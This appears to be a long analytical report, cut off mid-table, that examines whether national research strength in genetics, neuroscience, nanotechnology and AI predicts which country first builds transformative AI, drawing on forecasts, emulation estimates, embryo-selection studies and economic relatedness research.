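# Does national investment in genetics, neuroscience, nanotechnology and AI predict which country first reaches transformative AI?

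## The claim and how it can be tested

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Nobody knows which country will build it first, and people base their guesses on different things, such as money, computer chips or political systems. Another guess is that the countries that lead in genetics, neuroscience, nanotechnology and AI research will get there before the rest. This report calls this the enabling-fields argument. An enabling field is a field of research whose results make a later technology possible or cheaper, as solid-state physics did for the computer. The test of the argument is whether it predicts the first country better than a simpler method would.

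The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings on a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. AI qualifies if it can do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that then drives such a transition. It also qualifies if it can perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Finally, an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, qualifies if it becomes the main driver of the transition. Karnofsky meant the term to be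 wider than "artificial general intelligence", a machine able to do any intellectual task that a human can, so it could include a system that only sped up a few important sciences.

People tend to miss how high the bar for transformative AI is. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Consultants also speak of AI "transforming" a business, but according to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), such changes, and even the mass surveillance that AI already allowed, fell far short of an industrial revolution.

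Karnofsky's two versions can also be met at different times, since a system might be able to do most paid work years before it does so. Under the detailed version, a country is first as soon as its system has that ability, but under the rough version no country is first until some economy has changed. That economy may not be the one where engineers trained the system. It is sensible to combine the two versions and define the first country as the first to build a system that goes on to change an economy in this way.

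### Why these four fields

The list of fields has two sources, and the better known is the work of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) has a chapter on "GNR", for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he called three overlapping revolutions. By robotics he chiefly meant strong AI, machines with intelligence at or above the human level. His essay *Reinventing humanity* places all three revolutions in the first half of this century. The book also covers neuroscience. One chapter discusses hardware that could match the brain's computing capacity, including carbon nanotubes and molecular computing. The next discusses reverse engineering the brain to find its "software", with nanobots, robots built at the scale of molecules, as a scanning tool.

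The claim's other source is *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), a report edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge and sponsored by the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce. It covered four fields: nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The modern list replaces the last three with genetics, AI and neuroscience. Roco and Bainbridge argued that the fields were merging because all of them could increasingly work on matter at the nanoscale, and they wanted the US government to make the merger a national research priority.

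Neither grouping was a forecast of who would build AI. Roco and Bainbridge were concerned with human performance. Kurzweil describes AI as one of three revolutions that overlap in time, which is a much weaker relation than depending on one another. The difference is clearest for genetics, where Kurzweil's chapter covers gene therapy, cancer, ageing, cloning and similar topics. A reader could accept all of it and still see no reason why the country with the best cancer genetics should have the best AI.

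Treder (2011), in *Geopolitics in the 21st Century*, asked which nations, or powerful non-state actors, would be friendliest to AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. The futurist Zoltan Istvan, in *What If One Country Achieves the Singularity First*, thought it likely that an AI would belong exclusively to one nation. He had argued earlier that whichever country got there first would probably rule the world indefinitely. Governments have held a milder version of this view. China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country the leading AI power by 2030, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *China's Advanced AI Research* that the plan also aims at a "first mover advantage".

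### Three premises

Put together, these pieces make an argument with three premises:

1. Research in genetics, neuroscience, nanotechnology and AI leads to transformative AI.
2. Investment in those fields produces a lead in them.
3. The lead stays inside the country that paid for it, for long enough to matter.

The conclusion is that the countries which invest most in these fields will reach transformative AI first.

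Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "leads to" means in the first premise. It could mean only that results from these fields contribute something to AI. That is easy to accept, but a country could then be ahead in all four fields and still lose to a rival with more chips. If it means that a lead in these fields determines who is first, whatever other advantages rivals have, the conclusion follows, but the premise is much harder to believe. A defender will probably want a reading in between, that a lead in these fields helps when other things are equal. The conclusion then also holds only when other things are equal, and someone has to check whether they are.

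A second difficulty is that AI research is itself one of the four fields. A country ahead in AI research obviously has a better chance of building advanced AI, so an index of all four fields could look successful because of that component alone. The interesting claim is that a country's standing in genetics, neuroscience and nanotechnology improves a forecast that already takes its AI research into account.

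A defender can also give up the premises and keep the forecast. Strength in several demanding sciences might predict which country reaches transformative AI first even if it doesn't help cause the breakthrough, because it might be a sign of something else that helps in building AI, such as good universities. Ian Bremmer, founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, reasoned somewhat like this in Axios' *The war to create the singularity* (2017). He expected the breakthrough to come in the United States, partly because it had the best universities and the most innovative private sector, and partly because he thought groundbreaking AI would come from combining insights across many disparate fields, which Beijing would find hard. This is perhaps the most defensible form of the enabling-fields argument, but the size of the budget matters little in it, since Axios had asked Bremmer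 why America would win when China was spending far more on AI.

### Spending, output and the ability to build

"Investment" can mean government spending on research or total research spending, which also includes what companies, universities and charities spend. "Leading" can mean producing the most research, measured by papers, citations and patents, or being able to build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. A country can rank high on one of these four measures and low on another.

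In 2017, Axios assumed that China was outspending the United States on AI. The Next Web (2026) puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The two statements are about years eight apart, and the second leaves out government spending. Rankings by total research spending also depend on the measure. In OECD figures, the United States and China have for years spent the most in absolute terms, while Israel and South Korea have spent the most as a share of national income.

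The ranking changes again when countries are compared by output. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), China leads in the number of AI publications, in citations and in patent grants. South Korea has the most AI patents per head, and Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head. The United States leads in notable models, which the research organisation Epoch AI lists for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for high citation. It produced 50 in 2025, while China produced 30. Each of these five countries therefore leads on some reasonable measure of AI strength.

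Paper and model counts diverge partly because different institutions produce them. In 2025, industry produced 87 notable models on its own and academia produced one. A country's universities can therefore publish many papers while its companies build few models, or the reverse.

Notable models are a broader category than frontier models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines many AI benchmarks into one score per model. By that score, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. A forecaster relying on publication counts would have predicted that China would lead.

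The choice of measure also largely determines which country or region ranks first when broader inputs are compared. The Washington think tank Brookings (2020) considered what technological leadership would require and put China ahead in digital investment, the United States in business innovation and Western Europe in tax and transfer systems.

Premise 2 concerns the step from spending to output, while premises 1 and 3 concern the step from output to a working system in the same country. Evidence that research spending increases citations supports only the first step.

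### Which country, and first at what

Google DeepMind is the standard example of a lab that is hard to assign to one country. Its founders set it up in London, and Google, whose parent company Alphabet is Californian, bought it for $500 million, by Karnofsky's figure. Google designs many of its own AI chips, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. The researchers come from many countries. An old South China Morning Post article, *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, describes an American lead with Alphabet and its "London-based DeepMind" at the head.

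Anyone who counts models by country has to decide which country each model belongs to. Epoch AI records the country or countries associated with the developing organisation, and it lists Google DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. In a version of the capabilities table that runs to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores 152, with overlapping margins of error. So the statement that every frontier model since 2023 is American holds only if a shared model counts as American. If the two countries split the credit equally, Britain had a share of the frontier in late 2025.

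Stanford HAI uses Epoch's data but credits a model to a country if at least one author works at an institution there. This rule should favour Britain, because Google's models include those from London-based DeepMind. The figures for 2025, twelve notable models for Google and only one for the United Kingdom, seem hard to reconcile under that rule unless nearly all of Google's models were credited to the United States alone. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) describes its figures in one place as based on the location of the "primary organization" and in another as a tally in which one model can count for several countries. Whether Britain looks like a serious contender depends on which description of the counting method a reader accepts.

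The choice of convention affects whether the evidence supports the enabling-fields argument. If British research funding helped to produce the people who built DeepMind, premise 2 held up in Britain. Premise 3 also held up if the resulting models count as British, but it failed if they count as American, since another country then got the benefit. The convention should be fixed in advance so that defenders and critics cannot each pick the one that suits them. The laboratory's location is the better basis for judging whether research funding benefits the country that provides it, and the owner's legal home is the better basis for judging which state gains power. Where the two give different answers, a forecast should report both. Legal jurisdiction may still give a state little control. Bremmer told Axios that he expected private companies to make the breakthrough and doubted that any government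 could regulate them effectively.

To test which country was first, we need to date each system, and the order can depend on whether we use the date it was announced or released. According to Epoch AI's table, OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model between those dates, on 20 January 2025. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) records that R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. That was the best model Americans had released, not necessarily the best they had built. If laboratories keep their strongest systems private for long periods, outsiders may learn who was first only long afterwards, or may credit the wrong country.

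### What a useful predictor must do

A predictor here is something measurable in advance that improves a forecast over a simple baseline. One such baseline is the country that leads now, which on Epoch's measure is the United States. Another is the largest economy, which is the United States at market exchange rates and China after adjusting for local prices. The online essay *China-AI forecasts* uses a slightly more complex method, based on economic growth and the rule of law. It argues that China would probably be able to compete with the United States and its allies if it became a rich country, but probably won't become one without legal reform. Its reasoning doesn't involve genetics or nanotechnology. If a four-field index predicts the same country as these simpler methods, with the same confidence, it adds nothing to the forecast, even if that country wins.

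A useful predictor must also separate close contenders, such as the United States and China. Large, rich countries do more of every kind of research than small, poor ones, so almost any measure of science will correlate with almost any measure of AI across all countries. An index could therefore rank the United States and China far above Portugal without helping to predict which of the two will reach transformative AI first.

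It must also do so years ahead. Over that span, the enabling-fields argument has its best chance against the simple baselines, because leads decay and basic research takes a long time to produce results. That chance depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it grows out of present systems within a few years, the firms now in front will most likely build it, and this year's neuroscience budget will come too late to matter. If it needs an idea that nobody has had yet, a broad scientific base could matter a lot. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, held the second view in 2017. He told Axios that nothing researchers were working on would lead to superhuman intelligence, that a "wild new idea" was necessary, and that the chance of one was about 5 percent in any decade. He also named China as the likely winner. Progress since then, much of it from scaling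 up neural networks, has made the first view much more plausible. Still, predicting which country will be first depends partly on predicting when transformative AI will arrive, which Karnofsky put among questions that are "nearly impossible to forecast".

The last limit is that transformative AI will arrive for the first time only once, with two serious contenders, so the result can provide only weak evidence for a rule that predicts the winner. Suppose a rule that is right about such contests 80 percent of the time correctly predicts this one. A coin toss would have had a 50 percent chance of being right, so the odds that the rule is 80 percent accurate rather than no better than a coin toss rise by a factor of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. For an infallible rule, the factor would be only 2. Five correct predictions in a row would raise the odds for the 80 percent rule about tenfold (1.6 to the fifth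 power), but this event provides only one test. Any rule that names one of the two countries has a fair chance of being right, whether it uses genetics budgets or Olympic medals.

So the evidence has to come from earlier technologies, comparisons across many countries, and the smaller race to build the most advanced AI from one year to the next. Using any of these assumes that it resembles the race to transformative AI. Successive frontier models are probably the closest comparison, but they are far from independent trials because the same few firms, with much the same staff and suppliers, build most of them.

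## How each of the four fields could lead to transformative AI

Genetics, neuroscience, nanotechnology and AI research would contribute to transformative AI in different ways, although the enabling-fields argument treats them alike. AI research produces AI systems, and nanotechnology produces parts for the computers that run them. Neuroscience might supply ideas for new systems, or even make it possible to copy a brain. Genetics has the least direct route, because its best-known contribution would be more intelligent researchers, who would still have to build the AI.

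In an article for The Conversation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that several paths should eventually lead to human-level machine intelligence, but that nobody knew which would do so first. Programmers could borrow some principles from the brain, or work from mathematics with little help from biology. They could use enormous computing power to make up for what they didn't understand, or copy a particular person's brain in software. An indirect path would begin by raising human intelligence, for example through genetic engineering. *SRG 4*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists two more paths, brain-computer interfaces and better-organised networks of people. Bostrom thought interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, because implants carry health risks and the senses are already good at getting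 information into the brain.

In the book, the number of paths is a reason to expect that somebody will get there, but it doesn't help to say who. A forecast for one country needs two numbers for each route: the probability that this route reaches transformative AI before the others, and the probability that the country is first if it does. Multiplying the two and adding up the results gives

P(country first) = sum over routes of P(route comes first) × P(country first given that route)

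This is the law of total probability, so if the list of routes is complete and no outcome counts twice, people can disagree only about the numbers. A lead in neuroscience raises a country's chances on the routes that need neuroscience. How much it raises the country's overall chances depends on how likely those routes are to reach transformative AI first.

### Genetics

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and compute a polygenic score, which adds up thousands of small genetic effects to predict a trait. If the trait is intelligence, the parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

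Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, analysed what this could achieve. Their best-known result comes from a simulation of ten million couples, which the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) describes. Choosing the best of ten embryos added 11.5 IQ points on average, compared with choosing one at random. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the whole population, but Shulman and Bostrom assumed 7.5 among one couple's embryos, because siblings resemble each other. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

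That would be the gain from a score that made no mistakes. With a real one, the gain shrinks in proportion to r, the correlation between siblings' scores and their actual abilities:

expected gain = 1.54 × 7.5 × r

The correlation has to hold within families. A score's accuracy in the general population can come partly from differences in upbringing between families, and that part is useless for choosing among embryos because siblings share much of their upbringing. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, makes the same point and concludes that selection for a continuous trait such as height or intelligence has limited use. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), at King's College London, note that polygenic prediction of behaviour in the population works best for cognitive and educational traits. How much of this accuracy remains in comparisons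 of siblings is disputed. The best current scores seem to reach a correlation of around 0.4 within families, which gives a gain of 4.6 points, though some of the higher estimates come from companies that sell the scores.

Clinics' customers have heard similar figures. *How to Make Superbabies*, a forum post in favour of the technology, put the gain from Heliospect's service at roughly 3 to 7 IQ points. But most patients have fewer than ten healthy embryos. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis with data from 2016 and 2017, put the median at around five, and some of those don't survive freezing or fail to implant. With ten embryos, the best genetic score of 2016 should have added about 3 points. When Gwern modelled the losses in two groups of IVF patients, the expected gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Scores have improved since then, but better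 scores don't prevent these losses.

Suppose nevertheless that a tenth of a country's children gained 5 IQ points. Gwern doubts that more than about a tenth of Americans would ever go through IVF for this purpose. Among those children, the share with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 0.14 percent to 0.38 percent. In the whole generation, it would rise to only 0.16 percent, an increase of less than a fifth. Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects over 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic.

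The children then have to grow up. According to Gwern, the first baby from selection on several traits at once was born in mid-2020. If that child starts doing research at 25, it will be in 2045. A country that began a large programme today would get its first researchers from it in the early 2050s.

Iterated embryo selection could have much larger effects. Laboratories would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, cross these to make new embryos and repeat the process. Each cycle might take six months or less, so many generations of selection would fit into a few years. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says that this could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations, and that the main obstacle is making sperm and eggs from stem cells. Gwern estimated that the technique was more than ten years away, possibly decades, and that the first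 optimised embryos would cost perhaps $1 million to $100 million. The same 25-year wait would then follow.

MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), a post by an AI safety institute, suggests that iterated selection could change how artificial general intelligence arrives, if it arrives this century. The condition matters because the technique can only affect AI that comes late. The people born through it would contribute to AI through their research. In The Conversation, Bostrom expected smarter humans to bring machine intelligence forward by making faster progress in computer science. A country with an exceptional generation of researchers would still need to provide them with computers and persuade them to stay.

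### Neuroscience as a source of ideas

There is a stronger case that neuroscience has already helped. Artificial neural networks began in the 1940s as simplified models of nerve cells. Bostrom noted that programmers already knew that the brain is a neural network, learns through reinforcement and processes perception in a hierarchy. All three features have counterparts in modern AI. He thought a few more basic principles might be enough for "neuromorphic AI", which borrows from biology without copying it faithfully.

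Neuroscience's past contributions to AI don't establish that the next advance will also come from neuroscience. Researchers at DeepMind, including co-founder Demis Hassabis, argued for continued exchange between the two fields in a 2017 article. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) cites that article for the view that the fields continue to contribute to each other. One way to test this view would be to count how often current AI papers cite neuroscience, either directly or through one intermediate paper.

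*Epistemic integration* measures the flow in the other direction, from AI into neuroscience. It maps citations and co-authorships and finds that AI has become a distinct specialty within neuroscience, drawing on different disciplines from the rest of the field. Among researchers in this specialty, those who trained in neuroscience, mostly on its biomedical and clinical side, publish few AI-related papers, while those who moved into neuroscience from technical subjects publish many more. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) follows the citations of AI-related papers across the field and finds that their spread has been limited except during periods of success.

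These results don't settle how much neuroscience has contributed to AI, but they complicate the use of national statistics. If people with AI skills move into neuroscience and do much of the computational work there, a country strong in AI may become strong in neuroscience as a result. Strength in the two fields would then be correlated across countries even if neuroscience contributed nothing to AI.

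Neuroscience and AI may also have drifted apart. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), modern AI architectures differ fundamentally from brains despite the similar vocabulary. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and metal frames rather than feathers. Both sources come from people who want more work on brain emulation, so they have some interest in stressing the difference. Still, the comparison seems right, though limited. Discovering a new type of synapse, for example, does not by itself show anyone how to train a better language model.

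Brain-inspired AI, on which China has its own programmes, would draw on more than one of the four fields. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, Informatica, 2017) distinguishes it from AI that programmers design from the ground up and from the emulation of a particular brain. According to Eth, brain-inspired AI needs computing hardware and a conceptual understanding of how the brain works, while emulation needs knowledge of the brain's details. Engineers could fill gaps in the conceptual understanding with their own algorithms, but the more gaps they fill this way, the less the result depends on neuroscience.

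In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which predates his book of the same title, Bostrom thought that approaches based on biology were more certain to succeed eventually, because researchers can take apart the one system they know to be intelligent. He added that some "unnatural or hybrid approach" might well get there sooner. A forecast of which country will be first depends on speed, so a route that is certain to succeed in 2080 is irrelevant if another succeeds in 2035.

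### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would use neuroscience most fully. It means running a detailed computer model of a scanned brain so that it thinks as the original did. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer would have the memory or report that it was missing.

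Building a brain emulation takes three steps. First, researchers record the activity of neurons in a living brain. Then they map the wiring by slicing a dead brain into very thin sections, imaging these under microscopes and tracing each neuron from one section to the next. Finally, they fit a computer model to both sets of data. Progress so far varies greatly between animals, as Schons describes.

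| Animal | Neurons | Complete wiring map | Most advanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | yes, since 1986 | basic movement, no learning |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | yes | responses in feeding and grooming, with most of the brain switched off |
| Mouse | 70 million | no | single regions, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | no | all neurons, with mostly guessed wiring |

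The human entry is a model with 86 billion neurons that researchers at Fudan University in China ran on 14,000 graphics processors in 2024. It simulated about five minutes of biological time at 1/120 of the brain's speed. The researchers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell. The model therefore contains very little information about anyone's brain, though it shows that computers are approaching the size needed to simulate one.

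Mapping a brain's wiring has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost $16,500 per neuron for the worm in the 1980s and about $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae. For mice, Schons estimates that proofreading alone, in which people correct the tracing software's errors, costs about $1,000 per neuron. The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that a full mouse map would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough, though elsewhere in the same essay he says low hundreds of millions. Much of the saving comes from PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research that cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Progress towards emulation therefore depends partly on AI tools, in this case one built by an AI company.

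Recording of neural activity has improved more slowly than brain emulation requires. Microscopes can follow a million neurons at about 20 readings a second each, or 20 million readings a second in total. Schons estimates that a whole human brain would require 17.2 trillion a second, nearly a million times as many. Even in the worm, the best recordings cover about half the neurons, and only while the animal is held still. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recording in larger brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future, so researchers would have to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, or which biological details an emulation can leave out.

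Eth had expected this problem. He argued that much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and synapses, and that scans of dead tissue show structure but not activity. He therefore thought emulation was unlikely without nanoscale neural probes, sensors that could monitor many synapses in a living brain. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed doing without such probes by combining mass scanning of dead tissue with laboratory experiments on neurons. Progress since then has mostly followed their plan, which counts in its favour. But the remaining obstacle is the one Eth described, and the probes don't exist yet.

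Forecasts put human brain emulation decades away. Schons suggests the first could come in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says "likely a few decades", but one of the institute's scientists worked on the 2025 report, so the two forecasts are hardly independent. Sandberg and Bostrom earlier estimated a 50 percent chance by 2064, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

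*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, compares such dates with the author's expectation that artificial general intelligence will probably arrive within five to ten years, and concludes that emulation will almost certainly come too late to be first. The essay argues that an emulation would take about another year even with superintelligent AI, because somebody would still have to fix, slice, stain and image the tissue. The models that Schons has in mind are also generic, with data from many brains. The essay adds that they probably couldn't learn, and a mind that forgets everything after a few minutes would not transform an economy.

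Still, national investment could buy a lead most cheaply in emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. The LessWrong essay puts annual spending in the low tens of millions of dollars, so a billion dollars, which any large country could afford, would equal 10 to 50 years of spending at the current rate. According to *Superintelligence 27*, another part of the reading guide, Bostrom thought that emulations could also extend the front-runner's lead and let the same group go on to develop AI with little disturbance. So the step from spending to leadership looks fairly sound for emulation, but there is no good reason to think that emulation will come first.

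Bostrom expected emulation research to contribute to brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude copy of a human mind, so the money might also pay off sooner. But the LessWrong essay judges neuroscience's expected contribution to AI progress to be small. It estimates that $100 million for emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The estimate is rough and covers only emulation research, a small part of neuroscience, but it would have to be too low by a factor of several hundred for a country to gain even a year that way.

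### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is an input to the other fields' routes and has no route of its own. Of the technologies that Eth considered, computing hardware was the only major one that all three of his paths required directly, and he saw nanotechnology as a way to improve that hardware. He expected it to matter more as silicon reached its limits and materials such as carbon nanotubes replaced it. Nanotechnology's other contribution would be neural probes, which would help only the routes that involve the brain.

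Emulation would also need a lot of hardware. The LessWrong essay estimates that running one human emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, a standard AI processor, mainly because of the memory needed to hold the state of every synapse. A country without access to advanced chips would therefore struggle on this route too, however good its neuroscience.

A country can lead in nanotechnology research without having the best chips. The field includes making particles that carry drugs into tumours, studying single sheets of carbon atoms and improving battery electrodes, and little of this work helps anyone make processors. Chip makers have to print billions of transistors on a wafer and get nearly all of them right, day after day, at a price customers will pay.

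A made-up example shows why that is a separate skill. Suppose a firm makes chips in 1,000 steps, and each step ruins one chip in a thousand. Only 37 percent of its chips survive (0.999 to the power of 1,000). If a rival ruins one in ten thousand at each step, 90 percent survive. Both firms may have read the same papers, and either could make one working chip for a journal article, but the rival would have more than twice as many to sell. The difference comes from long experience with particular machines, and it won't appear in a count of publications.

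Kurzweil and Eth both saw the carbon nanotube as a possible successor to silicon, and scientists have written many papers about it. The chips that train frontier models in 2026 are still made of silicon. A laboratory breakthrough could change that, and general nanoscience would then have contributed to transformative AI, but manufacturers would first have to learn to mass-produce the new device.

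Chips are also traded internationally, so a country can lead in AI without leading in chip manufacturing. Taiwan makes almost all the leading chips, yet the strongest models are American. Export controls can change who gets the chips, but where they remain easy to buy, better hardware may even weaken a front-runner's position. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought that more hardware would give small projects a better chance against large ones.

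### AI research

AI research is the most direct of the four routes to transformative AI. Eth thought that building AI from the ground up would require sufficiently advanced software research and computing hardware, and that the two together would be enough. Each also speeds up the other, because faster computers let researchers test more algorithms, and better algorithms help engineers design chips. In 2017, he wrote that very little AI research explicitly aimed at general intelligence. The largest AI companies have since made it their stated goal.

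The method behind today's frontier models doesn't fit neatly under any of Bostrom's headings. It takes its layered network from the brain and its training procedure from mathematics, and it owes much of its success to computing power. Bostrom's 2009 remark about a hybrid approach was a good guess, but hybrids are harder to assign to a single route. For example, a future system that combines current training methods with one decisive idea from neuroscience might count for either the AI route or the brain route. A sensible rule would be to credit the route whose expertise other groups lacked. If dozens of laboratories had the computers and the engineers, and only one had the neuroscientific idea, the system would count for the brain route.

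AI research can be applied quickly, since a company can use a better training method in its next model. It has also begun to speed up the other fields, as it did with brain mapping, and this could increase AI's lead over them. If progress in deep learning stalled, brain emulation would become more important. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that emulation and deep learning have different bottlenecks, so a slowdown in one need not slow the other. The brain routes therefore deserve some weight, even from someone who expects current methods to succeed.

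### Putting weights on the routes

The following numbers are only an illustration. Give current AI methods a probability of 0.85 of reaching transformative AI first, the brain-based routes 0.10 and genetics 0.05. Suppose that a certain country has a 0.8 chance of being first if current methods succeed, but only 0.3 on each of the others. Its overall chance is

0.85 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.725

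Now let the country invest heavily in neuroscience and genetics, until its chance on both of those routes is 0.9. The total becomes

0.85 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.815

Dominating the other two fields added nine percentage points to the country's overall chance of being first. Raising its chance on the AI route from 0.8 to 0.9 would have added almost as much (8.5 points). A rival far ahead in the other two fields, with a chance of 0.9 on each, but with only 0.2 on the AI route would have an overall chance of 0.305. A lead in a field therefore helps a country only in proportion to how likely that field is to be the route to transformative AI.

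A supporter of the enabling-fields argument can reply that the weights are wrong. With 0.5 for current methods, 0.4 for the brain and 0.1 for genetics, the same investment would raise the country's chance from 0.55 to 0.85. These weights would have been easier to defend in 2009 than now. They might become reasonable again if transformative AI had still not arrived by 2050, because by then emulation might work and the first selected children would be adults. For now, a 0.05 weight for genetics looks generous, because that route requires current methods to fail for about 25 years and then give way to something that only an enhanced generation could find.

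Nanotechnology could improve the country's chances on every route by giving it better access to chips. If it raised each of the three chances by 0.05, the total would also rise by 0.05. If neuroscience raised the country's chance by the same amount on the brain-based routes alone, the total would rise by 0.005. By this estimate, nanotechnology is the most valuable of the three fields outside AI, but only for a country that is strong in chip making and can keep enough of the chips for its own laboratories.

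## What statistics across countries show about research strength and new technologies

The chances in that calculation were made up. Economists have tried to measure something close to them, namely how much strength in one field raises a country's chance of success in another. They have mainly used data on exports, patents and scientific papers, for which long records exist. Their results are the best quantitative support for the enabling-fields argument.

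### Relatedness

Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues (2007) reasoned in *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations* that a country can take up a new product more easily if it already makes things that need similar skills, suppliers and institutions. Nobody can list all these requirements, so they inferred the similarity from exports. If countries that export one product well also tend to export another well, the two products probably need similar things. Relatedness is a measure of this kind that records how often two fields or industries occur in the same places. Economists take it as a sign that the two draw on shared skills.

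To calculate relatedness, Hidalgo and colleagues first identified the products in which each country is specialised, meaning those that make up a larger share of the country's exports than of the world's. Suppose that 20 countries are specialised in shirts, 25 in blouses and 15 in both. Then 75 percent of the shirt countries are also specialised in blouses, and 60 percent of the blouse countries are also specialised in shirts. The relatedness of the two products is the smaller figure, 0.6. They calculated this for every pair of 775 products and found that 65 percent of the values were below 0.2, so most pairs are only weakly related.

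A country's overall closeness to a product that it doesn't yet export well is its density:

density = summed relatedness to the target of the fields in which the country is specialised ÷ summed relatedness to the target of all fields

In a simplified example with invented values, AI is the target and only three other fields exist: computer science, with a relatedness to AI of 0.5, neuroscience, with 0.2, and genetics, with 0.1. A country specialised in neuroscience and genetics has a density of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, while a country specialised only in computer science has 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Counting fields would put the first country ahead by two to one, because a count ignores how closely each field is related to AI. A ranking that gives genetics, neuroscience, nanotechnology and AI research equal weight has the same defect.

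Hidalgo and colleagues tested whether density predicts new specialities by taking products that a country barely exported in 1990 and checking which had become specialities by 1995. For 79 percent of products, average density was higher in the countries that became specialised in them than in those that didn't. A country's chance of becoming specialised in a new product within five years was almost nil if the relatedness between that product and its closest existing speciality was 0.1, and about 15 percent if it was 0.8.

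The same pattern appears outside exports. *The Principle of Relatedness* (Hidalgo, Balland and colleagues, 2018) brings together studies of industries in Swedish and Chinese regions, patents in American cities and research areas in whole countries. It plots three cases (products, patents and research areas), and in these the probability of entering a related activity was eight to twenty times that of entering an unrelated one. The result for research areas is the most useful here, because if neuroscience or nanotechnology turned out to be closely related to AI, a country strong in that field would be much more likely than others to become strong in AI research too.

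Pinheiro, Alshamsi and colleagues (2018) found that 92.8 percent of new exports in 93 countries from 1970 to 2010 were more related to what the country already did than the average product open to it. If countries had picked new products at random, about half would have met this standard. Forecasting also requires a different figure, the share of related products that countries go on to take up. According to the 2007 figures, that share is about 15 percent over five years, even for products very close to one of the country's specialities.

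The rule has exceptions. According to the 2018 review, technological relatedness matters less in advanced economies than in developing ones, and policy has succeeded in moving Chinese regions into relatively unrelated industries. These exceptions make the rule harder to apply to AI, because the two main contenders for transformative AI are the United States, which is an advanced economy, and China.

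### How much relatedness adds to a forecast

A predictor has to improve on a simple baseline. *Evaluating the Principle of Relatedness* (Li and Neffke, 2023) reports almost exactly this test, using employment figures for 415 industries in 927 American cities in 2011 and 2019. The baseline used little more than the size of the city and the national size of the industry. Li and Neffke then added density, calculated in 32,480 different ways, and measured how well each version predicted held-back data. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation that a model accounts for, so a perfect score is 1.

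| Model | Size of local industries | Growth of local industries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without relatedness | 0.666 | 0.060 |
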